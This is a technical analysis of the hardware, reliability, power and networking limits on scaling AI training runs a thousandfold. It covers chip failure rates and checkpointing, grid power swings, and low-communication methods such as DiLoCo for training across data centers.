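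SemiAnalysis (2026) described the company's plans for larger groups of 144, 576 and 1,152 chips, the larger two of which would span several racks. Going from 72 to 144 chips would quadruple the bandwidth threshold if everything else stayed the same.

These plans appear to have slipped. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, relays a SemiAnalysis report that problems with a large circuit board inside the new rack caused the delay. Nvidia also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to the same report. Shilov (2026) points out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that the company later said its roadmap was intact but didn't address the reported delay. For now, developers who use Nvidia chips will probably have to plan around groups of 72.

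Google connects far more chips directly. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips, which Google designed for training. The trade site ServeTheHome calls the pod a single scale-up domain. A second network, Virgo, can connect more than 134,000 chips.

A TPU 8t pod has 9,600 chips, 133 times as many as an NVL72 rack, but they are less directly connected. Any chip in the rack can reach any other through a switch. The pod's chips form a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. The longest route in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. A pod arranged as 20 × 20 × 24 would need up to 32.

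Such a grid suits tensor parallelism, in which chips can exchange most data with their neighbors. Expert parallelism is harder on a grid because a token may have to travel to any chip. For its inference chip, Google replaced the grid with a layout in which groups of chips connect directly to one another, so the longest path among 1,024 chips is seven hops instead of 16. Google kept the grid for its training chip, so a pod of those chips can have plenty of bandwidth but longer delays between distant chips.

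### Costs outside the model

No training run has tested these limits. Grok 4's training used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fortieth of the lower threshold. The simulation agrees with the hand calculation, but the two share most of their premises, so their agreement mainly confirms the mathematics.

The clusters needed for a direct test don't exist either. Lee and colleagues report that Meta's Prometheus cluster has hundreds of thousands of chips and will have about 1 million when complete. Google says its software can run one training job on more than 1 million TPUs (Gupta and Mugazambi). A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need roughly 13 million GB200 chips.

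Some of the model's simplifications make the limits look too high. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other, and they assume that every expert receives the same number of tokens. They also assume that each token goes to only one expert per layer, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends each token to six, which creates more traffic. Because the clusters would have plenty of memory, they assume that activations are never recomputed. The model also largely ignores the network's layout and congestion.

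Cost could limit training runs before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars at the 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100. Newer chips lower that cost, but a run would have to be another 20 times larger to reach the latency limit.

The model also assumes that chips never break down and always work at a constant speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures in clusters of a million or more chips to be difficult but probably manageable.

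## Failures and power swings in synchronized clusters

At the failure rate Meta reported in October 2026, something would interrupt a job on a million chips about every three minutes. Each interruption can idle the whole cluster, because the chips work in step. Working in step also makes their power demand rise and fall together, which can disturb the electricity grid.

### How one failure stops every chip

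Every training step includes an all-reduce, which can't finish until every chip has sent its share, so when one chip fails, the rest soon go idle. The failed chip usually held a slice of the weights and optimizer state that no other chip in its copy of the model has.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the other chips can't carry on when a server fails because the usual communication software needs a fixed list of members. The operators have to stop the job, replace the faulty server and reconnect all the chips. The chips then load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and optimizer state, and repeat the steps they had completed since it was saved.

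Larger clusters stop more often. If one chip, with its share of the servers, cables and software, causes an interruption every 47,000 hours on average, it will run for more than five years between them. A thousand such chips will stop a job every 47 hours. In general,

time between interruptions = chip-hours per interruption / number of chips

### Measured interruption rates

Lee and colleagues measured the figure of 47,000 chip-hours on Meta's Prometheus cluster while training a model called Muse Wonder. Firmware fixes and other changes later raised it above 54,000. Goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time that produces lasting progress, was over 85% in pretraining and over 90% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have lost less time because groups of chips can generate practice answers independently.

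Two earlier Meta jobs had different interruption rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one per 51,000 chip-hours. Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day for a later job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that is one per 83,000 chip-hours.

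| Job | Chip-hours per interruption | Share of time spent on effective training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 51,000 | Over 90% |
| Later Meta job, 32,000 chips | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Muse Wonder on Prometheus | 47,000 | Over 85% in pretraining, over 90% in reinforcement learning |

Prometheus looks slightly less reliable than the Llama 3 cluster, but the difference may only reflect which interruptions Meta counted. Llama 3's training also had 47 planned interruptions, and including them lowers its figure to 46,000 chip-hours per interruption. Llama 3 used H100s, while Prometheus uses newer chips, including the GB200, which is about 2.5 times as fast. Prometheus's chips could therefore do more than twice as much arithmetic between interruptions.

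These rates also vary too much between clusters for a precise forecast. *TrainMover* (2024) cites another Meta figure, 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, or only about 8,000 chip-hours per failure.

If "a thousand times larger" means a thousand times the compute, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 13 million GB200-class chips. At one interruption per 47,000 chip-hours, the run would stop every 13 seconds, or about once every 12 training steps under Zhang and colleagues' batch-size law. If it means a thousand times the total parameters, through more experts, the number of interruptions depends only on the number of chips and the length of the run, but the checkpoints would be a thousand times larger.

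### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time away from training, but rare ones mean repeating more work after each failure. Suppose each save stops training for s seconds, the job saves every T seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average. Saving takes a share s/T of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 seconds of work, a share T/(2M). The total loss is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives

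T = √(2 × s × M)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule, after John Young, who derived it in 1974, and John Daly, who refined it in 2006. With the best interval, saving and repeated work together take a fraction √(2s/M) of the time, not counting restarts.

The table applies the rule to Prometheus's original interruption rate, assuming that each save stops training for 10 seconds and each restart takes 10 minutes.

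| Chips | Time between interruptions | Best time between saves | Lost to saving and repeated work | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 7.6 minutes | 4% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 11% | 35% |
| 1 million | 2.8 minutes | 58 seconds | 34% | More than the available time |

Faster saves would solve only part of the problem. Cutting the pause from 10 seconds to a tenth of a second would reduce the 34% in the last row to about 3%, but a restart would still take longer than the average gap between failures. If failures come at random, and as often during a restart as during training, only about one restart in 35 would finish before the next failure, so the cluster would do almost no training.

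After considerable work, Meta could restart training on 100,000 chips in roughly ten minutes. Finding replacement servers could take up to five minutes if it returned all the chips to its scheduling system and requested them again, but keeping a few spare servers ready removed most of that delay. The first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the software had to compile code and load data. Restarts take longer as clusters grow, even though less time is available for them. Connecting the chips to one another took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

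Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 of those minutes for training, or 44%, and less once the chips repeat lost work. Meta's own records suggest that 18 minutes is pessimistic, since the failure rate from its 32,000-chip job implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 chips, which would leave 80%. The case against full restarts is therefore debatable at 100,000 chips. At a million, either rate rules them out because failures would average less than 10 minutes apart.

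### Recovering from memory

Every copy of the model in a data-parallel run holds the same parameters, so a replacement chip can get its state from a healthy copy instead of from storage. Google did this when it trained the first Gemini models, and goodput in the largest job rose from 85% to 97% (*Gemini*, 2023).

Google also kept spare hardware idle. A spare chip is useful only if the network can substitute it for a failed one, which used to be hard for chips wired in a grid. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a job on 128 second- or third-generation TPUs needed 128 idle neighboring chips. Newer TPU pods have optical switches that can join separate blocks of chips. An Ironwood pod can run four jobs of about 2,000 chips each and keep 16 of its 144 blocks, or 11%, as spares.

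### Restarting one copy of the model

A better remedy is to let the healthy copies continue while the damaged one recovers. Google did this for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several 8,960-chip pods of TPU v5p in more than one data center. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected group of chips and resumed training after tens of seconds. Waiting for replacement machines would have taken 10 minutes or more. While the group recovered, the rest kept training at about 97% of normal throughput.

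The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to these reconfigurations and half to rare cases in which they failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks that engineers needed while debugging the model, so about 89% of the elapsed time produced lasting progress.

Meta's version lets a copy rejoin without making the others wait for it to catch up. Suppose 11 copies are about to run step 100 and a twelfth is returning. While the others compute, the twelfth downloads the state they had after step 99. It contributes zeros to the gradient sum, receives the total, and applies the same update as the others. All 12 copies are then identical and can run step 101 together.

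Meta tested this once at full scale, on 98,000 H100s training 12 copies of a dense model with several trillion parameters. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that it would raise the share of effective training time from 44% to 80%. In each 18-minute period, the cluster would run with all 12 copies for 8 minutes, run with 11 copies for 7 minutes, and stand still for 3:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) In the test, all the chips stopped for about three minutes when the copy failed and for another 100 seconds when it returned. With those pauses, the same calculation gives about 72%. The 80% figure seems to rely on two fixes that Meta expected to halve the first pause but had not yet retested at that scale.

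Dropping copies also shrinks the batch, which could affect what the model learns. Meta tested this on 256 chips with small mixture-of-experts models trained on 500 billion tokens. The final loss was not noticeably different, even when three copies were missing at once for thousands of steps. The loss fluctuated more in the short term, but lowering the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the share of healthy copies smoothed it. It is less certain whether this holds for a frontier model trained for months.

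Google and Meta used different hardware and measures, so their results don't show which method is better. *FailBench* (2026) says that no published study had compared such mechanisms across training methods on the same cluster. Its test system covers only crashes, not slow chips or wrong results.

Restarting copies separately deals well with the loss of capacity. The share of copies out of action at any moment is roughly

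chips per copy × repair time / chip-hours per interruption

This is about 3% for any number of copies, assuming 8,192 chips per copy, 10-minute repairs and Prometheus's original rate. It would be 9% with 25,000 chips per copy, roughly the number in the enlarged version of Llama 3's layout.

The harder problem is the short pause that each failure imposes on all the other copies. A million-chip run could pause for up to 17 seconds per failure and lose no more than 10% of its time. Google's method comes close to that, but Meta's software waited 60 seconds before it concluded that a chip had failed. A run on 13 million chips could pause for only 1.3 seconds per failure, about one training step, to stay within the same 10% limit. Its developers would need much faster failure detection, more reliable hardware, or loosely coupled sites, where a failure at one doesn't immediately stop the others.

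### Slow chips and silent errors

A chip that slows down can waste more computing time than one that crashes, because the job keeps running and the fault may go unnoticed. The other chips have to wait for the slow one in every step. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which network problems and competing programs on the same machines slowed training by 35% on average.

A slow chip is hard to spot because every chip's progress drops at once. Meta's monitoring software measures how long each chip spends in shared communication operations. The slow chip spends the least time there because it arrives last, when the others are already waiting. In a related test, Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang. The software identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases and included it on a short list in the rest.

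Silent data corruption is harder still to detect, because the chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes these errors to faults in circuits that the chip's error protection doesn't cover. According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors, even large ones, fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm.

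In one case at Meta, the values of 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to more than 10 million. Engineers traced the error to a faulty server by finding which machine held that part of the model. On the 32,000-chip job, similar numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. All 37 came from seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days.

Google shortened the search by making its calculations exactly repeatable. When a step's statistics look suspicious, the chips run it again and compare checksums, short numbers that summarize each chip's results. A chip whose two results differ is faulty. During Gemini 2.5's training, the system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in 6,700 of all steps, revealed real corruption. Google could usually identify a faulty chip within minutes, while the search could take many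 hours on earlier runs. An error too small to make a step look suspicious would still go undetected.

Llama 3's developers found six cases in 54 days, or one per 3.5 million chip-hours. At that rate, a run on 13 million chips would have a detectable case about every 16 minutes.

### Why power demand swings

A chip draws close to its maximum power while it multiplies matrices and much less while it waits for data. An H100's power use can fall by 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). If 100,000 H100s running at their 700-watt limit all fell by that much together, the site's demand would drop by about 56 megawatts. Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3, for example when all the chips waited for a checkpoint to finish or the whole job stopped.

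Power plants can't keep up with such changes. NVIDIA says generators can take between one minute and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden increase in demand. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) explains that repeated swings can also do more harm than a single large one. Engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA wrote the paper, which is based on measurements from production clusters.

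Parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and small pushes at those frequencies build up large oscillations. Connected regions of a grid can oscillate against each other less than once a second, and neighboring generators between about 1 and 2.5 times a second. The shafts of large turbines twist back and forth from about 7 times a second upward, and prolonged twisting can crack them. In the training job that Choukse and colleagues measured, power varied mostly at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

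A run with a thousand times the compute would probably fall in the same range, because the six batch-size laws allow 0.4 to 2.1 seconds per step, or roughly 0.5 to 2.5 steps per second. If 13 million chips drawing a kilowatt each paused together and cut their power by 80%, demand would drop by about 10 gigawatts. Overlapping communication and computation better would make the dips shallower, but it wouldn't prevent the drop when a failure stops the job.

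Grid operators have recorded oscillations from data centers, though training doesn't cause all of them. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reviews records from Dominion, an American utility. One shows a data center's load cycling 0.4 times a second, which engineers first mistook for grid instability. Another oscillation, at nearly 15 cycles a second, lasted about two hours and came from a data center's backup power equipment. In 2019, in an incident unrelated to AI, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused power swings of about 200 megawatts until operators disconnected it. Choukse and colleagues warn that large training jobs could cause larger swings.

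### Smoothing the load

Utilities can limit how many megawatts a site may add or shed per second, and how strongly its demand may vary at critical frequencies. Choukse and colleagues examine three ways to meet such limits and recommend combining them.

Software can steady a cluster's power use by giving waiting chips useless work. One program, Firefly, monitors each chip's activity and starts extra matrix multiplications when that activity drops. It slowed training by less than 5%, but the extra work wasted energy, and checking the chips every millisecond tied up ordinary processors.

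Chip firmware can do something similar without a separate program. On the GB200, NVIDIA lets operators set a minimum power level and limit how fast power rises and falls. The chip can also keep its power draw high for a set time after the work stops, which also wastes energy.

Batteries or capacitors in the rack can instead store energy during the dips and release it during the peaks. Nvidia's GB300 racks store about 65 joules per chip, which cuts the average peak demand on the grid by about 30%, according to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers with Distributed Energy Storage* (2026). But 65 joules can offset an 800-watt change for only 0.08 seconds, and covering a one-second pause would take 12 times as much storage. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* says the smoothing hardware in some Nvidia racks wears out within one to two years,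 though the paper is presenting Oracle's own software alternative.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's trial of the software method at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200s. Meta's power sensors were too slow to switch the extra work on and off in time, so its program runs constantly. The program can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, and it does less work when its own instructions slow down, a sign that the chip is busy with training. It removed the power pulses from training completely and slowed training by less than 3%.

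Smoothing can also delay recovery from failures. In Meta's 98,000-chip test, a failure stopped every chip at once and set off the power smoother, which accounted for 45 seconds of the resulting three-minute pause.

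## Training across several data centers

A run with a thousand times today's compute, 10²⁹ FLOP, would need 13 gigawatts for its chips alone if it used 13 million chips drawing a kilowatt each. The largest AI data centers now draw about one gigawatt. In 2024, all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest hub in the United States, together had connections for about 5 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. The run would therefore have to use many sites, probably in several regions.

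Developers can keep training synchronous, with every site combining gradients at every step, and pay for enough long-distance fiber. Or they can change the training algorithm so that sites communicate rarely.

### Synchronous training over long-distance fiber

If each site holds complete copies of the model, only gradients have to travel between sites. Each site first adds up the gradients from its copies, then sends a single total to the other site.

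Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a message between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart takes at least 5 milliseconds. The table shows how fast the link between them must be for the gradient exchange to finish during the backward pass, which takes about two thirds of a step. It assumes dense models at the Chinchilla ratio, 90-day runs, 16-bit gradients, and batches that grow according to Zhang and colleagues' law.

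| | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 900 billion | 29 trillion |
| Gradient sent each way per step | 1.8 TB | 58 TB |
| Time per step | 6.8 s | 1.1 s |
| Link speed needed each way | 3.2 Tbit/s | 630 Tbit/s |
| Delay from distance | 0.005 s | 0.005 s |

Distance itself hardly matters for exchanging gradients, but it would make tensor parallelism impractical. Llama 3's largest model needs 504 sequential all-reduces for each portion of text, so a delay of 5 milliseconds per all-reduce would add 2.5 seconds.

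The link between data centers would need about 3,200 terabits per second if "a thousand times larger" means total parameters, added as experts with no extra arithmetic. It would need more than 100,000 terabits per second if the number of active parameters grew a thousandfold and the training data grew in proportion.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how far synchronous training across sites could scale by 2030. It pessimistically assumed that data would travel around an 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber linking major American data centers. Communication would delay each update by 110 milliseconds, leaving time for 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a training run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

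Bandwidth sets a tighter limit. A single network switch in 2024 carried 51.2 terabits per second. Exchanging the 8-bit gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model through it would take about 5 seconds, which caps a 300-day run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can run many switches in parallel. Epoch AI expected links of 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second between pairs of sites by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The 630 terabits per second in the table would take 13 of the 2024 switches.

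Epoch AI therefore expected electricity to run short before bandwidth did. It estimated that by 2030 a single campus could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and a network of American sites could support runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A run a thousand times larger would be near the top of the first range and well inside the second.

Developers already train across sites, though mostly over short distances. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra in several data centers, and it trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one. OpenAI confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster. SemiAnalysis described three Google sites around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. It forecast that high-bandwidth fiber would join the four into a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

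Network companies now sell equipment for longer distances. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on "scale-across" networks, which connect data centers in different regions.

Chips have to wait where the links between data centers are slower. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Gandhi and colleagues at Microsoft Research India, 2024) describes a system that shares long-distance bandwidth more efficiently among the parts of a training job. It shortened training but didn't remove all the idle time, so the researchers built a second system that uses the remaining idle time to serve users of other models.

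### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, lets each site train by itself for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it at Google DeepMind from methods for training on many people's devices. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site takes a number of ordinary training steps, often between 30 and 500, on its own share of the text. It uses Adam or a close variant and doesn't contact the other sites.
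3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average difference as a gradient and updates the starting parameters. Every site receives the result, keeps its own Adam averages, and begins the next round.

Suppose a parameter starts at 10, and the local steps bring it to 9.2 at one site and 9.6 at another. It has fallen by 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.6 on average, so simple averaging would set it to 9.4. The outer optimizer instead uses momentum, which carries part of each change into later rounds. With an outer learning rate of 0.4 and momentum of 0.9, the first update is 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.46, which moves the parameter to 9.54. If the average fall stayed at 0.6 in every round, the second update would be 0.65 and later ones would approach 2.4. Momentum therefore builds up changes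 that continue in the same direction and largely cancels those that reverse from round to round.

Exchanging differences moves as much data as exchanging gradients, but it happens only once per round. In the 2023 experiments, a model trained on eight groups of chips performed as well as one trained synchronously, and the groups communicated 500 times less.

### Spreading the exchange over time

The original method sends all the data at once, so the sites still need a fast link, which sits unused for most of the round. They also have to stop training until the exchange finishes. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. The sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time, for instance a few layers. They keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge it a few steps later. They also send each number in four bits,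 but add the numbers up in 32 bits.

One exchange every 100 steps, with its traffic spread evenly over those steps, would cut the bandwidth needed for the 900-billion-parameter model in the table from 3,200 gigabits per second to 21 with 16-bit numbers, or about 5 with 4-bit numbers. On the same schedule, the 29-trillion-parameter model would need about 1,000 gigabits per second with 4-bit numbers, instead of 630,000.

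Simulations by Douillard and Donchev's team give similar savings. Keeping chips computing 95% of the time on a 100-billion-parameter model took about 300 gigabits per second between sites with ordinary data parallelism, and 1 to 5 with Streaming DiLoCo. The team adds that the required bandwidth can fall as models grow, because each step takes longer and leaves more time for the exchange. That wouldn't help a thousandfold run with a 90-day deadline, because its steps have to become shorter.

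The outer optimizer also needs memory for a second copy of the parameters and for its momentum. The team calculates that this adds two thirds to the memory for parameters and Adam's averages. Streaming keeps most of the addition off the chips, which need only the current fragment's share, and ordinary server memory can hold the rest. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the extra memory on the chips is about 2%.

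### What infrequent communication does to the loss

Copies of a model trained separately at different sites diverge, and averaging them could lose some of what each has learned. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this effect on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each method and size. They then trained models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters with settings predicted from the smaller ones. In these experiments the copies exchanged their changes every 30 steps. The table shows how far the final loss was above or below that of ordinary training on the same amount of text.

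| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than ordinary training. Their results support this for two copies but are less clear for four. The power laws fitted to the smaller models imply that four copies should overtake ordinary training at a few billion parameters, but they stayed about 0.3% behind from 2.4 billion to 10 billion. The settings for the larger models were predicted, so better tuning might close the gap.

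These gaps are small, but according to the power law for ordinary training, a developer would need about 6% more compute to offset a loss that is 0.3% higher, and about a quarter more to offset one that is 1.1% higher.

Part of DiLoCo's success comes from its occasional outer update, which helps even at a single site. With only one copy of the model, and so nothing to average, the update still lowered the loss at every model size. At 10 billion parameters, one copy and two copies reached the same loss, so adding a second site did not measurably raise the loss at that size.

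Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works best with larger batches. They estimate from their fits that the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model trained across two sites is about three times the best size for ordinary training. If this holds in bigger runs, DiLoCo would ease the limit that the critical batch size sets on training speed.

Exchanging updates less often saves a lot of bandwidth but raises the loss, though less so for larger models. In a simulation of Llama 3's largest model, keeping chips busy 95% of the time required 324 gigabits per second with ordinary training, 34 with an exchange every 100 steps, and 13 with one every 300.

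### Sites that don't wait for each other

In these versions of DiLoCo, one slow or broken site still holds up the rest at every exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence. Each group of chips, called a learner, sends fragments of its parameters to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program can update a fragment as soon as one learner has sent its version. If there is time to spare, the program waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text.

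In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the chips did useful work only 84% of the time when each update waited for all eight learners. Updating after the first report raised this to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a brief wait after the first report kept the chips fully busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

The method also limits how far failures spread. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed once a year on average. Together, these chips failed about as often as 13 million chips would at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3's training. The table shows the simulated goodput.

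| Arrangement | Goodput |
|---|---|
| One synchronous group that stops for every failure | 18% |
| One synchronous group that can drop failed parts | 40% |
| 8 learners | 80% |
| 16 learners | 86% |

The team simulated the failures and the chips, but trained real models at a smaller scale under the same pattern of interruptions. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens scored about the same with and without failures.

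Without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, it averaged 68.0 on text tasks and 55.3 on image tasks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Its image scores were slightly lower at all three dense model sizes in this comparison, but a 2-billion-parameter model trained on much more text did better with Decoupled DiLoCo on both kinds of task. Using 16 learners instead of eight lowered the scores a little. Four-bit exchanges raised the loss by 0.09%, while two-bit exchanges raised it by 32%.

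Acker and colleagues had less success with the variant they built in 2025, which produced worse models than ordinary training did, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues.

### Runs over real long-distance links

Google also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional synchronization.

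The speedup is plausible, because an all-reduce of that model's 16-bit gradients among eight sites would take one to three minutes over such links. But engineers would not normally plan a large synchronous run with so little bandwidth, and the team calls the comparison "somewhat contrived". The distant learners also trained about as fast as learners in one building, which is a more useful result.

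Bandwidth would be a far bigger obstacle than the speed of light, even between data centers on opposite sides of the world. A signal would take at least 72 milliseconds to travel each way between sites 9,000 miles apart, but sending the full 16-bit gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model over a 25-gigabit link would take 20 seconds.

Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, works over home internet connections. It trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Like DiLoCo, Agora lets copies of the model take local steps and synchronizes them in the background, but it averages only a small part of the parameters each time.

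Avraham and colleagues report that the final loss came close to that of a conventional run, and that Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of available computing power as a cluster of H100s. In smaller experiments, training still worked when machines differed tenfold in speed, but went worse when fewer than about 85% took part in the averaging. Judging by its reported speed and efficiency, Agora's whole network had the peak computing power of only about 40 H100s, whereas a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 for 90 days.

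### Objections about scale and memory

All these experiments used far less compute than a frontier run. Training the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and Agora's model took slightly less. A typical strong model of 2026 takes more than 3,000 times as much, and a run a thousand times larger than that would take more than 3 million times as much.

Supporters reply that DiLoCo's disadvantage shrinks as models grow, so small tests should overstate it for large models. The results for two copies fit that argument, but the results for four don't clearly fit it, and a 13-gigawatt run would need about a dozen of today's largest sites. Developers could reduce the risk by training synchronously among neighboring sites and using DiLoCo only between regions, which would keep the number of separately trained copies small.

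Another objection to DiLoCo is that it divides the text among sites but not the model, so each site has to hold the whole model. The memory figures in *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) imply that a 535-billion-parameter model would need at least 44 Nvidia B200 chips at each site.

This requirement rules out most volunteers but not large data centers. Even the 29-trillion-parameter model of a thousandfold run would fit in a few dozen racks, and a gigawatt site has thousands. The requirement would be harder to meet if "a thousand times larger" refers to total parameters, since 900 trillion parameters would need about a thousand racks at every site.

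Agora avoids the problem by using pipeline parallelism over the internet. It splits the model into seven stages, and each contributor's machine holds only one. The stages have to exchange activations for every portion of text, which would normally overwhelm a home connection. Agora therefore restricts them to a form that takes about a hundredth of the data. Nobody has shown that such heavy compression works for frontier models.

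### Why reinforcement learning tolerates distance

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centers than pretraining because much of the work is generating practice answers. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of three stages. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program or another model assesses them, and a training step updates the parameters.

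Generation needs only the forward pass, so it would take about a quarter of the arithmetic if training used every generated token once. It takes a much larger share of the elapsed time because the model has to write each answer one token at a time, which Besta and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck.

Sites can generate different answers without exchanging gradients or activations, and they send back only text and a few numbers about it. Ten thousand answers of 20,000 tokens each, at 8 bytes per token, come to 1.6 gigabytes, about a thousandth of the size of the gradient of a 900-billion-parameter model.

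The training site has to send updated parameters in the other direction. That model's parameters take up 900 gigabytes as 8-bit numbers, and sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 72 seconds. The generating sites can keep writing answers with the old parameters in the meantime. Answers from a slightly outdated model can make training less stable, so developers limit how many updates out of date an answer may be. A few milliseconds of network delay make no difference when an answer takes minutes to write.

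A generating site also needs less memory, because it stores no gradients or optimizer state. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 29-trillion-parameter model would fit in two or three NVL72 racks. Generation needs working memory on top of that, but training requires thirty or more racks. A developer could therefore keep the training step at one well-connected site and generate answers wherever power is available.

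## Whether these limits would slow the doubling of training compute

On present evidence, communication between chips would delay a thousandfold increase in training compute by months. Shortages of chips, power and money could delay it by years, and companies may decide against runs that large.

In these estimates, "a thousand times larger" means a thousand times the training compute, or about ten doublings. A model with a thousand times the active parameters, trained on a thousand times the data, would need about twenty. Adding experts increases total parameters with hardly any extra compute, so the compute trend can't be used to predict when models will have a thousand times the total parameters.

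### The trend since 2012

In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. That period began with a model trained on two gaming graphics cards, so early budgets were easy to multiply. If the rate had continued, the largest run would have passed 10³¹ FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

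Later estimates of growth were lower and closer together. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom later founded Epoch AI, collected data on many more models and found a doubling time of about six months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put growth at four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI now estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

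At fivefold annual growth, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings of 5.2 months each, or 4.3 years. The confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of 3.9 to 5 years. If growth continued at the fivefold rate from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029.

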